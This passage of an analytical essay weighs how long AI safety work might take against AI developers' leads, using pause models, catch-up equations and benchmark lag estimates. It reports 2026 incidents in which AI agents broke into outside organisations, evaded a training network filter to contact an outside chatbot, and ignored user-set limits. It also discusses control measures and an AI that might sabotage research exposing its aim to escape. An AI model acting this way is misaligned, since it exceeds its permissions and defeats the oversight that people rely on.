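Alexander gives several reasons for not waiting longer. The agreement might collapse, as arms control treaties have. A country that had hidden 1.5 per cent of its chips could gain a decisive advantage in a little over a decade. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let much smaller projects train dangerous systems, and the world would meanwhile remain exposed to other dangers, such as nuclear war, that advanced AI might reduce. These reasons to finish by about 2040 would be just as good if alignment needed thirty years. Alexander says that if the aligned AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure about superintelligence, people should give them that time.

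Plan A's ten years are also meant for more than the control problem. Kokotajlo told Axios in *First look* that delay would also give society more time to prepare, and the proposal deals with job losses and the concentration of power. A project concerned only with when its AI was safe to build might need less time than Plan A allows.

| Source | Length | What the length refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction to Soares's list | More than a year | Lead that a careful group needs |
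| Aschenbrenner | Six months | Example of a delay during the takeoff |
| *AI 2027* | About half a year | Repair in a fictional scenario |
| *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* | Most of 1 to 12 months | Time that a leading company could spend |
| Amodei | One or two years | Extra time that would greatly reduce the risk |
| Lifland | Many years | Slowdown needed to make the risk very small |
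| AI Futures Project | Ten years | Delay under an international agreement |

The shortest figures are mostly either illustrative examples or the time a project could spare for safety work. None is based on a measurement of how long completed safety work took, because nobody has yet made a superintelligence safe.

Amodei and Lifland may also disagree less about the difficulty than the table suggests, since they apply different standards. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of disaster is 20 per cent and each year of work halves it. Two years would reduce the risk to 5 per cent, which fits Amodei's description of greatly reducing it, but getting it below 1 per cent would take five. Two people could accept these numbers and still propose quite different delays, depending on how much risk they would tolerate. Amodei and Lifland may, however, disagree about whether a slowdown at home would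 be enough. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small probably requires international coordination. He reads Amodei as more optimistic about this, but notes that Amodei does not explicitly say so.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, leading AI developers stopped some of their work for safety reasons, which provides a few actual durations to compare with the estimates.

In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents being tested for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) meant to prepare the models for release. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, until 28 August.

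Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests. The company wrote on 31 August that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI ended the hold on its largest run, one of its agents got around a network filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

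A few days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits its users set. Shelving a release need not delay the next model, because the company's researchers can continue their work.

All these delays were responses to failures of security or conduct. The companies needed better barriers and monitoring to keep their agents inside test environments and within their permissions. They weren't trying to solve the control problem in those weeks. A barrier that holds today's agents may not hold a superintelligence, and an AI that behaves well behind a barrier may still have goals its makers would reject. So we can't conclude from a two-week pause that making a superintelligence safe would take a similar amount of time.

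The September incident suggests that even the smaller job was harder than it looked. OpenAI had spent part of the summer strengthening its controls, but an agent still found a way around one of them within a month. A company that sets the length of a pause in advance may restart before it has found every weakness.

A pause delays the final result by its full length only if it stops everything the result depends on. Lifland and his colleagues modeled a six-week postponement of a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training a language model, while other research continued. Dangerous capabilities arrived a median of only two or three days later, presumably because staff would use the six weeks to improve the run and work on other things. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay, but even a week would be short compared with the six-week postponement.

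They also modelled a waiting period, which Amodei proposed in November. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to improve later models. If such a rule took effect in January 2027 and also covered every small improvement, AI would take over all AI research about two months later, and nearly all white-collar work three and a half to five months later. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version as an experiment. In the model, keeping that up throughout the takeoff delays the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. Lifland stresses that all these medians come from wide ranges.

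The length of an announced pause is therefore a poor guide to the delay it causes. The 14-day rule would cause more delay than the six-week postponement, because it takes the newest model away from the researchers who would use it to build the next one.

### AI systems that do safety research

AI could also shorten the safety delay by doing much of the research. In the Plan C advice, the company prepares until AI makes its research staff about three times as productive. It then concentrates on safeguards and getting useful safety work out of its AIs. It stops making the AIs more capable once they could, with some further improvement, take over both AI development and safety research. The main pause starts then and lasts until the company trusts the AIs to manage the rest of the takeoff.

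The later the company pauses, the more capable its AIs will be and the more safety work each month of the pause will produce. But if the company's controls fail before then, it may never get to pause. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* treats this as a reason to stop sooner in some cases, though it generally favours accepting some early risk in exchange for more help from AIs later.

Work that humans have to do themselves limits how much time AI can save. Suppose the research would take people five years, and AI can speed up all of it except six months in which people check and understand the results. If AI does the rest ten times faster, the whole job takes a little over 11 months. If AI does it a hundred times faster, the job still takes six and a half months. Beyond that, only faster checking can shorten the delay much. Proponents of the Plan C advice think that smarter AIs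 would often have to wait for people to understand their work, so a company might gain little by making them smarter still.

People could check the AIs' work less if they trusted the AIs, but the research has to establish whether the AIs deserve that trust. An AI aiming to escape control might do good work on everything except the part that would expose it. In Plan A, the developers therefore keep the AIs in guarded data centres, have AIs from other companies and countries watch them, and read their written reasoning. They also study deliberately misaligned models to see what such systems would try. The developers take these steps before they rely on the AIs for research that people cannot easily check.

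Plan A expects these systems to do tens of billions of researcher-years of work, according to Astral Codex Ten, yet it still allows years for the job. This is partly out of caution, because people have to be satisfied with each step before they depend on the next. Some experiments also take a fixed time however many researchers are available. With a research force that large, a shortage of labour would no longer be a good explanation for a long delay.

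### If the missing ingredient is an idea

Estimates in months work best for tasks that people have done before, such as rewriting a program. Estimating how long it will take to think of something new is much harder.

Soviet physicists found a better hydrogen bomb design about twenty months after American tests had shown them that one existed. Alignment researchers have no comparable demonstration that a solution exists. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wrote that people might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. If so, another two years or a larger budget would not help much.

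In a simple model, safety depends on one idea, somebody is equally likely to find it in any month, and the average wait is ten years. The chance of finding it is about 5 per cent during a six-month pause, 18 per cent in two years, 39 per cent in five and 63 per cent in ten. If AIs do the research ten times as fast, the chance for a two-year pause rises to 86 per cent, assuming they are as capable of having the idea as people are.

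In this model, a project that has searched for two years without success still has an average wait of ten years ahead of it. In practice, its prospects would probably look worse than at the start, because two fruitless years are some evidence that the idea is harder to find than the project assumed. In a repair, by contrast, each finished task leaves less to do. A leader that treats the search for an idea like a repair may keep believing that it is nearly done.

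Some of the missing ideas may be philosophical. In a discussion of *AI 2040* on the Alignment Forum, one of the plan's authors agreed that making AIs good enough at philosophy may be very difficult, and wished the group had thought about it more carefully. The hope is that many people will make progress after having access to roughly human-level AIs for many years. This is reasonable, but there is no estimate of when that progress would come.

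The commenter who mentioned the Greeks wanted to use the time to make people more intelligent, so they would be better at finding the ideas. A member of the Plan A team replied that raising the intelligence of the whole population would be almost impossible in less than about 30 years. Whole brain emulation might be quicker. The Plan C advice suggests, with very low confidence, that powerful AIs and a huge, well-funded effort could achieve it in three to five years. In Bostrom's example of a six-month lead, the emulated researchers already exist when the six months begin.

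## How much delay a given lead can cover

A leader that only wants to finish first can delay for as long as its lead lasts. If L is the lead and D the safety delay, it needs

D < L

A project with a six-month lead could spend five months and three weeks on safety and still build the first superintelligence. But it would then have only about a week before a careless rival built the second. A leader that intends to stop its rivals has to keep part of its lead to do so.

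In Bostrom's six-month example, the leader finishes before the follower's AI reaches the crossover point. A leader that wants to preserve this advantage has less time to spend. Suppose an AI takes c months to get from human level to the crossover, and b more months to become superintelligent. A leader that delays by D months finishes in month D + c + b. The follower is L months behind the leader's original schedule, so it reaches its crossover in month L + c. The leader finishes before then if

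D < L − b

In the example, L is six months and b is three, so the leader can delay for just under three months. Bostrom doesn't consider using that time for safety.

The crossover may be too strict a limit. In Bostrom's growth model, an AI takes 18 months to go from the crossover to a thousand times its capability there, so under that limit a project with a six-month lead could not delay. Yet if it delayed for three months, it would still be about 120 times as capable as the follower when it reached the thousandfold level. After a five-month delay it would be 40 times as capable, and after a delay that left only a week of its lead, ten times as capable. Nobody knows how large an advantage a project needs to stop a rival, so the leader cannot be sure how much of its lead to keep.

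### What the six races would have allowed

The table applies the stricter limit to Bostrom's six historical gaps by subtracting three months from each. Bostrom does not do this subtraction himself. The three months come from his AI example, because bombs and rockets have no crossover point.

| Race | Gap | Delay the gap could cover if b is three months |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 months | 46 months |
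| Fusion bomb | 36 months | 33 months |
| Satellite launch | 4 months | 1 month |
| Human spaceflight | 1 month | 0 |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 months | 1 month |
| Multiple-warhead missile | 60 months | 57 months |

For human spaceflight, the subtraction gives minus two months, so a follower that close behind would reach its crossover two months before the leader finished, even if the leader did not delay.

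The choice of b matters a lot for the short gaps but very little for the long ones. If the last stage took nine months instead of three, the three short gaps would allow no delay, while the long ones would still allow delays of 27, 40 and 51 months.

If the leader wants only to finish first, it can use the whole gap for safety work. Any delay from 5 to 35 months then fits in the same three of the six cases, because no gap falls in that range. A project that needed six months for safety would have had enough time in the two bomb races and the multiple-warhead race, and so would one that needed two years. These cases therefore give no reason to think that a lead is more likely to cover a six-month delay than a two-year one.

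How much delay a lead can cover depends on how we date the events. If we use the alternative milestones for the fusion bomb, human spaceflight and the intercontinental missile, the lead is long enough for a six-month delay in five cases and for a two-year delay in only two.

A delay of 5 to 35 months fits in three of the six cases, but this also doesn't imply even odds, because the three short gaps all come from the same contest in rocketry. If we count that contest as one race, such a delay fits in three cases out of four. The record is more informative about extreme delays. A delay of two weeks fits in all six cases, and a ten-year delay, as in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, fits in none. But most estimates of the safety delay lie between these extremes.

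### Why catching up can take longer than the lead

So far we have assumed that the follower keeps its pace while the leader waits. But a follower that depends on the leader's discoveries should slow down when the leader stops making them.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this with a follower that progresses in two ways:

follower's speed = its own research + diffusion from the leader

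Let F be the leader's capability and f the follower's. Both are on a scale where 0 is an AI that fully automates the engineering work in AI development and 1 is an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The full equation is

df/dt = a·e^(γt)·φ(f)/φ(0) + δ·max(F − f, 0)

The first term is the follower's own research, which begins at speed a and grows at rate γ as the follower gets more computing power. The function φ is the productivity of research at a given level of AI, and in Gan's main case it rises tenfold as that level goes from 0 to 1. In the second term, δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The "max" ends diffusion once the follower is ahead, because it then has nothing left to copy.

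If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time has a simple formula. When the leader halts with a gap of G, the follower draws level after

T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG/a

The variable u measures diffusion relative to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. If u is close to zero, the catch-up time about equals the lead. The more the follower depends on diffusion, the longer catching up takes.

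For example, suppose the lead is six months and the catch-up time is twelve. The formula then requires u to be about 3.9, so 80 per cent of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. The gap closes as follows.

| Months since the leader halted | Share of the gap left |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 6 | 31% |
| 9 | 12% |
| 12 | 0% |

After six months, when the original lead would have run out, the follower still has almost a third of the gap to close. By the time it catches up, it is moving at about a fifth of its original speed.

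The six and twelve months are assumptions that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, which estimated that a rival four to eight months behind would need about a year to catch a halted leader. Nobody has measured how much of a follower's progress comes from diffusion, but Gan works out the share these figures imply. In his full model, where research speeds up as AI improves, the share is 81 per cent at first. The simpler formula gives 94 per cent for a four-month lead and 58 per cent for an eight-month lead.

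Gan keeps the lead at six months and varies where the follower's progress comes from. The extra time disappears if the follower does more of its own research.

| Follower | Share of progress from diffusion at first | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 81% | 12.0 months |
| More of its own research | 61% | 9.1 months |
| Still more | 41% | 7.6 months |
| Own research alone, just keeping pace | 0% | 6.0 months |
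| As much computing power as the leader | 0% | 4.4 months |

A project six months ahead could halt for a year before one follower caught up, but for less than five months before a faster one did. A follower with the leader's current computing power catches up in less than six months because it has more computers than the leader had at the same stage.

The twelve-month figure requires a very weak follower. Gan calculates that the follower's own research is worth what the leader could do with 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power. This might describe a company that mostly imitates, but two American companies with similar data centres would be much closer to the bottom of the table. The leader would therefore have the least time to spare against the rivals most similar to it.

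The equation also makes diffusion strongest when the gap is widest. If Bostrom is right that a follower can fall too far behind to copy the leader, a wide gap would close more slowly than the equation predicts. The model leaves out theft. A leader that relied on the formula and halted for a year could lose its whole lead in the first week if a rival stole its weights.

None of the six leaders stopped to let its rival catch up, so the historical gaps don't show how long it takes to catch a leader that has stopped. In the hydrogen bomb race, if the United States had stopped after its 1952 test, Soviet physicists would not have had the American tests of 1954 to alert them to a better design, and they might have needed more than 36 months to catch up.

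A government or company can also try to lengthen the catch-up time, but in Gan's model two ways of doing so fall far short of doubling it. Halving diffusion, which corresponds roughly to better secrecy, raises it from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, which corresponds roughly to chip export controls, raises it to 13.5.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

A leader can slow down without stopping completely. In the model, the follower can never overtake a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower's own research, because diffusion fades as the gap closes. The leader still loses most of its catch-up time, so it would have little time left if it later needed to stop.

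In Gan's main case, the leader is six months ahead. It normally uses half its computing power to improve its AI and completes the takeoff in 18 months. It could cut that share to 0.85 per cent without being beaten. Its takeoff would then last almost 47 months, a delay of 29 months, and the follower would catch up just as the leader finished.

Such a long delay does little for safety. The scenario starts from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a full-speed takeoff has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. When Gan adds a second project that also races and does less safety research, the chance rises to 80 per cent. If the leader halts for 12 months and moves the computing power it saves into safety research, the chance falls to 29 per cent. If it instead advances slowly for almost 47 months with a quarter of its computing power on safety, the chance is 67 per cent. Nearly all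 of that risk comes from the follower's AI, because the follower spends the extra months running increasingly capable systems that nobody has made safe.

All these figures assume that the first project to finish removes the danger from the other. If the follower carries on, the 12-month halt leaves a 94 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 99 per cent if both projects race. These probabilities are illustrative. But careful work by the leader helps much less if the leader cannot stop a careless follower or persuade it to adopt the same precautions, so finishing a week ahead may be little better than finishing second.

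A leader with far more computing power can wait longer than its lead, fall behind, and still finish first. In one of Gan's cases, the leader waits 36 months and the follower passes it after about 12. The leader's computing power doubles every six months, so that power has grown 64-fold by the time the leader restarts, and the leader completes the takeoff in month 39.6, before the follower does.

Relying on this would be dangerous because the follower would have the most capable AI in the world for about two years and could use it against the leader. The leader would then go through the whole takeoff in less than four months, which leaves little time to notice new problems.

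### When nobody knows how long safety will take

To use the inequality, the leader also has to estimate D, which depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator could promise both a ceiling on the chance of catastrophe in any month and a delay of no more than 12 months, which represents the time a rival would need to catch up. In his scenario, the ceiling is about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies. Without any safety research, the final AI would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers must halve the danger almost six times.

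Gan estimates that one halving takes at least 2.9 months if all the computing power goes to safety. The full reduction therefore takes at least 17.2 months, slightly less than the 18 months of a full-speed takeoff. He gets this rate by fitting his model to the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict regulation would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. If research is less productive, the minimum time grows in proportion.

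The delay grows much faster because it includes only the time beyond the first 18 months. The figures below apply his formula to a range of productivities.

| Productivity of safety research | Minimum time | Minimum delay |
|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 17.2 months | None |
| Three quarters of that | 23 months | 5 months |
| Half | 34 months | 16 months |
| A quarter | 69 months | 51 months |

A leader that overestimates the productivity of its safety research by a factor of two could expect to need no delay when it actually needs more than a year. If these assumptions are even roughly right, adding a small margin to the expected delay would not be enough.

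These are the shortest possible times, because they leave no computing power for developing the AI. No plan can meet both promises if productivity is below 0.57 of the fitted value. Gan finds a plan that works from 0.69 upwards, but whether any plan works between these two values is unresolved. In Gan's plan, the company spends the first 12 months on safety research alone, then does the same development it would have done at full speed. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so this development takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety.

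In the scenario, the plan cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8 per cent even at the lowest productivity for which it works. But customers get nothing for 30 months, and a company that depends on their money probably could not survive that. If the regulator can rule out productivity below the fitted value, a cheaper version of the plan needs only seven and a half months of safety research before development resumes.

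A company can also preserve its lead by taking computing power for safety research from customer services instead of from capability work. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates that this could lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent without delaying any capability. The company would lose business, because customers would get 11.5 per cent less service during the takeoff than they otherwise would.

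This option may be smaller than it looks. In Gan's scenario, customers use 45 per cent of the computing power, but he cites one leading developer's accounts for 2026, in which at most 27 per cent of spending on computing went to serving paying customers. Extra computers also wouldn't shorten the safety work that people have to do themselves.

### When to spend the time

A month of safety work can achieve much more at one stage of a project than at another. The extreme case is Bostrom's team of emulated people, who turn a six-month lead into fifty thousand years of thought, or more than eight thousand years per month. With enough computers, they could also copy themselves to work on different parts of the control problem at once.

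However, research also involves experiments, and a one-hour experiment would seem to last more than eleven years to an emulation running at that speed. If the control problem is mainly philosophical or mathematical, the emulations might get the full benefit of their speed, but if they have to train and test AI systems, they would spend most of their time waiting for computers. The gain from more modest help is easier to estimate. AI that tripled the productivity of the whole project would let it do a year and a half of work in six months.

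The six-month lead in the example is only over other emulation projects, and a rival might build an AI without emulating anyone. Bostrom also warns that developing emulations first creates two dangerous transitions instead of one, because somebody would probably build a more powerful AI afterwards. He thinks this path is attractive only to someone quite pessimistic about ordinary humans' ability to manage the arrival of AI.

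Even without emulations, the leader has good reasons to save its spare time for the end of development, when researchers have systems close to the dangerous ones. They can then see which problems occur and test solutions on the models they intend to use. Amodei made a similar point when he said that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little.

In Gan's model, though, the best time to pause is usually at the start of the takeoff. Safety knowledge gained early protects every later system, while a late pause leaves a dangerous AI running during the wait. He expresses the value of an extra month as

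value of a month = m × A − w

where m is the share of later danger that a month of research removes, A is the danger still ahead and w is the danger of waiting a month with the current AI. At the start of the takeoff, A is large and w is tiny. After almost 16 months of an 18-month takeoff, the value becomes negative, because waiting then adds more danger than the research removes.

In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent. Starting the pause later helps noticeably only if safety research becomes more productive as AI improves and some of what researchers learn early no longer applies to the final systems. If research becomes three times as productive and half of the early learning no longer applies, the best pause begins in month 9, but it lowers the chance of catastrophe by only three percentage points more than a pause at the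 start.

The two views are closer than they seem, because Gan's takeoff begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and his early pause therefore already comes late in AI development. A leader could reasonably save its lead until that point and then use it promptly. The model assumes that the leader can recognise the start of the takeoff and knows how the danger will grow. A real project might lack this knowledge and so have trouble choosing the right month to pause.

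The value of a lead also depends on how the leader got it. Suppose a leader would finish in month 12 and its rival in month 18, giving the leader a six-month lead. The lead could grow to nine months if the rival slowed down and finished in month 21, or if the leader sped up and finished in month 9. In the first case, the leader has until month 21 to finish its safety work. In the second, it still has only until month 18, though it has an advanced system for more of that time. If the leader's faster progress also helps the rival finish in month 15, the lead is back to six months and the leader has three fewer months in total for safety work.

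For the same reason, a project's current lead may be a poor guide to its lead at the end of the race. A lead that comes from more computing power may last until the project needs it, but one that comes from a few secrets could be gone by then.

If the leader and follower agree to pause together, the lead no longer limits the length of the pause while both keep to the agreement. But Gan finds that breaking the agreement becomes easier over time, because both sides keep acquiring computers during the pause and a follower that secretly restarts can then close the same gap faster. In his main case, closing it would take 12 months if the follower restarted at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it restarted after a year and 5.7 months if it restarted after two. The visible gap between the two AIs stays the same during the pause, so anyone watching only that gap would miss the growing danger.

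The agreement therefore needs more and more monitoring. In an example with invented costs and benefits, both countries find the monitoring worth paying for until the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 19. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until at least month 31. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, its catch-up time would already be 4.4 months on the first day, so at the original cost the two countries would have no reason to sign.

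## How large the leads between AI developers are now

Gan's calculations assume a six-month lead. Several organisations have tried to measure the real leads between AI developers, and their results range from a few weeks to more than a year, largely because the organisations compare the leader with different rivals. The best American company is usually weeks ahead of its closest American rival, but several months ahead of the best Chinese developers and the best models that anyone can download.

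### Turning scores into months

AI models improve in many small steps, so the leads between developers can't be measured from the dates of first tests. Researchers instead test many models on the same benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), combine each model's results into one score and compare the scores with the models' release dates. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150 on the index.

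We can convert a difference in scores into months by looking up when the leader first had the follower's current score, or by dividing the difference by the rate at which the best score rises. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Another Epoch AI analysis gives a rise of about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before then.

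Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, and it scored 156.2. A week later OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2. The two-point difference in months is

2 / 15 × 12 = 1.6 months, or 2 / 14 × 12 = 1.7 months

Comparing dates gives a similar lead. OpenAI had passed a score of 156.2 by 5 March with GPT-5.4 Pro, and Anthropic reached that score six weeks later. Anthropic was therefore six or seven weeks behind, although the two companies released their April models only a week apart.

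This is less exact than it looks. Epoch's range is 153.1 to 164.1 for Opus 4.7 and 155.4 to 165.8 for GPT-5.5, and each range covers eight or nine months of progress at the current speed. Some of the error probably affects both scores in the same way, which makes the difference between them more certain than either score. Even so, we can't tell from the data whether OpenAI was ahead at all.

### The top company and the next

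GPT-4 held first place on Epoch's index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which reports an analysis by Epoch's Jaeho Lee. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Claude 3 Opus took first place in February 2024, and by June 2026 the lead had changed 17 times.

The seven-week figure is how long a single model holds the top score. A company's lead can last longer, because companies also replace their own models at the top. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 exactly seven weeks after GPT-5.4 Pro, and the new model beat the old one's score.

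A change of leader may also mean very little. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November 2025, and 23 days later OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 153.7. The difference equals about a week of progress, far less than the index can reliably detect. It is fairer to say that OpenAI caught up in 23 days, the same as the time between Gagarin's flight and Shepard's. Google had taken longer to catch up with GPT-5, whose score Gemini 3 Pro beat more than three months after GPT-5's release.

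A company that slows down alone therefore has between a few weeks and a few months before another American company catches up. A seven-week lead is long enough for a two-week pause like OpenAI's in August 2026, but not for the six-month delay that Aschenbrenner used as his example.

### Closed models and models that anyone can download

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model had trailed the best closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. Epoch had earlier found an average gap of three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

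For each day in the period, Epoch takes the best open model so far and finds the last date on which the record holder was not significantly better than that model. The lag is the time since that date. To test for significance, Epoch recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It treats the open model as having caught up if that model comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations.

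That is a lenient standard. If the open model has to have the higher score, the average lag grows to six months.

At 14 to 15 points a year, the 8-point lead equals 6.4 to 6.9 months, and Epoch's uncertainty range of 7 to 11 points equals roughly five and a half to nine and a half months. Epoch compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Six months is probably the most useful of all these figures, because a follower that comes out ahead in one recalculation out of twenty has not really caught up.

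The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Suppose a new open model matches a closed one released four months earlier, and no better open model appears for two months. Over those two months the lag grows from four months to six, and it averages five. Epoch averages the lag over all days, while other evaluators measure it only on the day the open model came out, when it is shortest. Bostrom's historical gaps also end on the day the follower arrived, so the other evaluators' figures are easier to compare with his than Epoch's are.

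The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures the lag in hacking ability this way. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, gives a lag of four to seven months. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for models from the first nine months of 2025.

The range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

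AISI gives less weight to the network attacks because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a stalled model lacks hacking skill or has lost track of a long plan. But the longer lag may be more relevant to a takeoff, because an AI that improves itself has to carry out long projects. A system that is good only at short tasks would still need people to connect them.

Both results concern leads that had already ended. A lead can be measured only after a follower catches up, so the data never include the current lead, which is the one a frontrunner would have to plan with. In April 2026, for example, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

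The figures from the autumn are at the long end of AISI's range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 result in which Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on hacking. In September, open models were about seven months behind on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

### American and Chinese developers

If all the American companies slowed down together, the lead that mattered would be the one over China. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei as writing that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead.

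Epoch AI found that every model to lead its index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The Chinese lag and the lag for open models are linked, because the best open models now come mostly from China. In Epoch's data from May 2026, the open Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6, more than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus at 149.1. Whenever the best open model is Chinese, the Chinese lag can't be longer than the open lag if both are measured the same way. The difference between the seven-month Chinese lag and the four-month open lag must therefore come from the longer period, the method or both.

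The US government makes its own estimates through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and concluded that it was about eight months behind. CAISI borrowed its method from school exams. It treats the models as students and the tasks as questions, and it assumes that

chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the ability of the model and δ the difficulty of the task. It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and expresses ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

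DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times better, so it would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. The American model closest to DeepSeek's in score was GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI gives a margin of error of 28 points for DeepSeek's score. OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, American models were gaining about 54 points a month, so the margin of error equals only about two weeks of progress.

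The choice of tests matters far more. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, the model was about as good as two-month-old American models. CAISI included tests that are not public and chose its set before seeing any results. A developer can tune its model to public tests, perhaps without meaning to, which Epoch gives as a reason its own figure for open models may be too low. CAISI belongs to one of the two governments in the race, so its estimate of eight months calls for some caution, but it is close to Epoch's average of seven.

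In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

Reports from the autumn disagree even about whether the US lead over China is shrinking or growing. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) covers an October analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence, in which China's gap with the US had fallen to a record low of 3 per cent, from 15 per cent earlier in the year. Less than two months later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggested that China's lag could grow from between three and six months to as many as nine.

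The 3 per cent is the difference between the best American model's score of 83.4 on a benchmark called LiveBench and the DeepSeek model's 81.1. Converting it into months requires knowing how fast the best LiveBench score rises. The gap also looks larger if we count mistakes, because the DeepSeek model lost 18.9 points, 14 per cent more than the 16.6 the American model lost. The nine months are a forecast, based on the expectation that Chinese companies will have less access to advanced chips and will find it harder to distil American models. Neither report is good evidence that the lag had changed much since the summer.

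### One model with six different lags

GLM-5.2 is a useful test case because so many people measured it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives another estimate, based on when a closed model first reached GLM-5.2's score on an index from the company Artificial Analysis.

| Measure | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim, for coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | Two months or less |
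| Artificial Analysis index, from yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks, from AISI | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking benchmarks, from CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| All skills together, from CAISI | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attack, from AISI | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Almost 7 months |

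Some of the differences arise because older benchmarks have become too easy. On three mathematics tests in CAISI's report, GLM-5.2 scored between 95 and 99 per cent. Mythos Preview scored in the same range, to within about a point, and was slightly behind GLM-5.2 on one of the tests. From these tests alone, there would appear to be no lead. But on a private test that asks models to rewrite programs in another programming language, Mythos Preview scored 80 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 42. On a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 21.

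In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which added to the confusion about the size of America's lead. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the best American models at front-end coding, the work of building what users see on a website. Until then, American companies and officials had taken comfort in estimates that the US was six to 12 months ahead of China.

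A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described a much weaker model. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in the 32-step network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tests of building attacks on a web browser's software, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so in about 20.

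Both reports can be right, because they measure different skills. The skill most relevant to the argument from lead times is AI research, which none of these lags measures directly. That research involves coding, but it also requires keeping a long project going, which open models have done worse at.

### Models that outsiders cannot see

All these lags are calculated from release dates, but a developer may have a model for months before releasing it. The measured lead is therefore too short if the leader holds its models back longer than its rivals do, and too long if a follower holds back longer.

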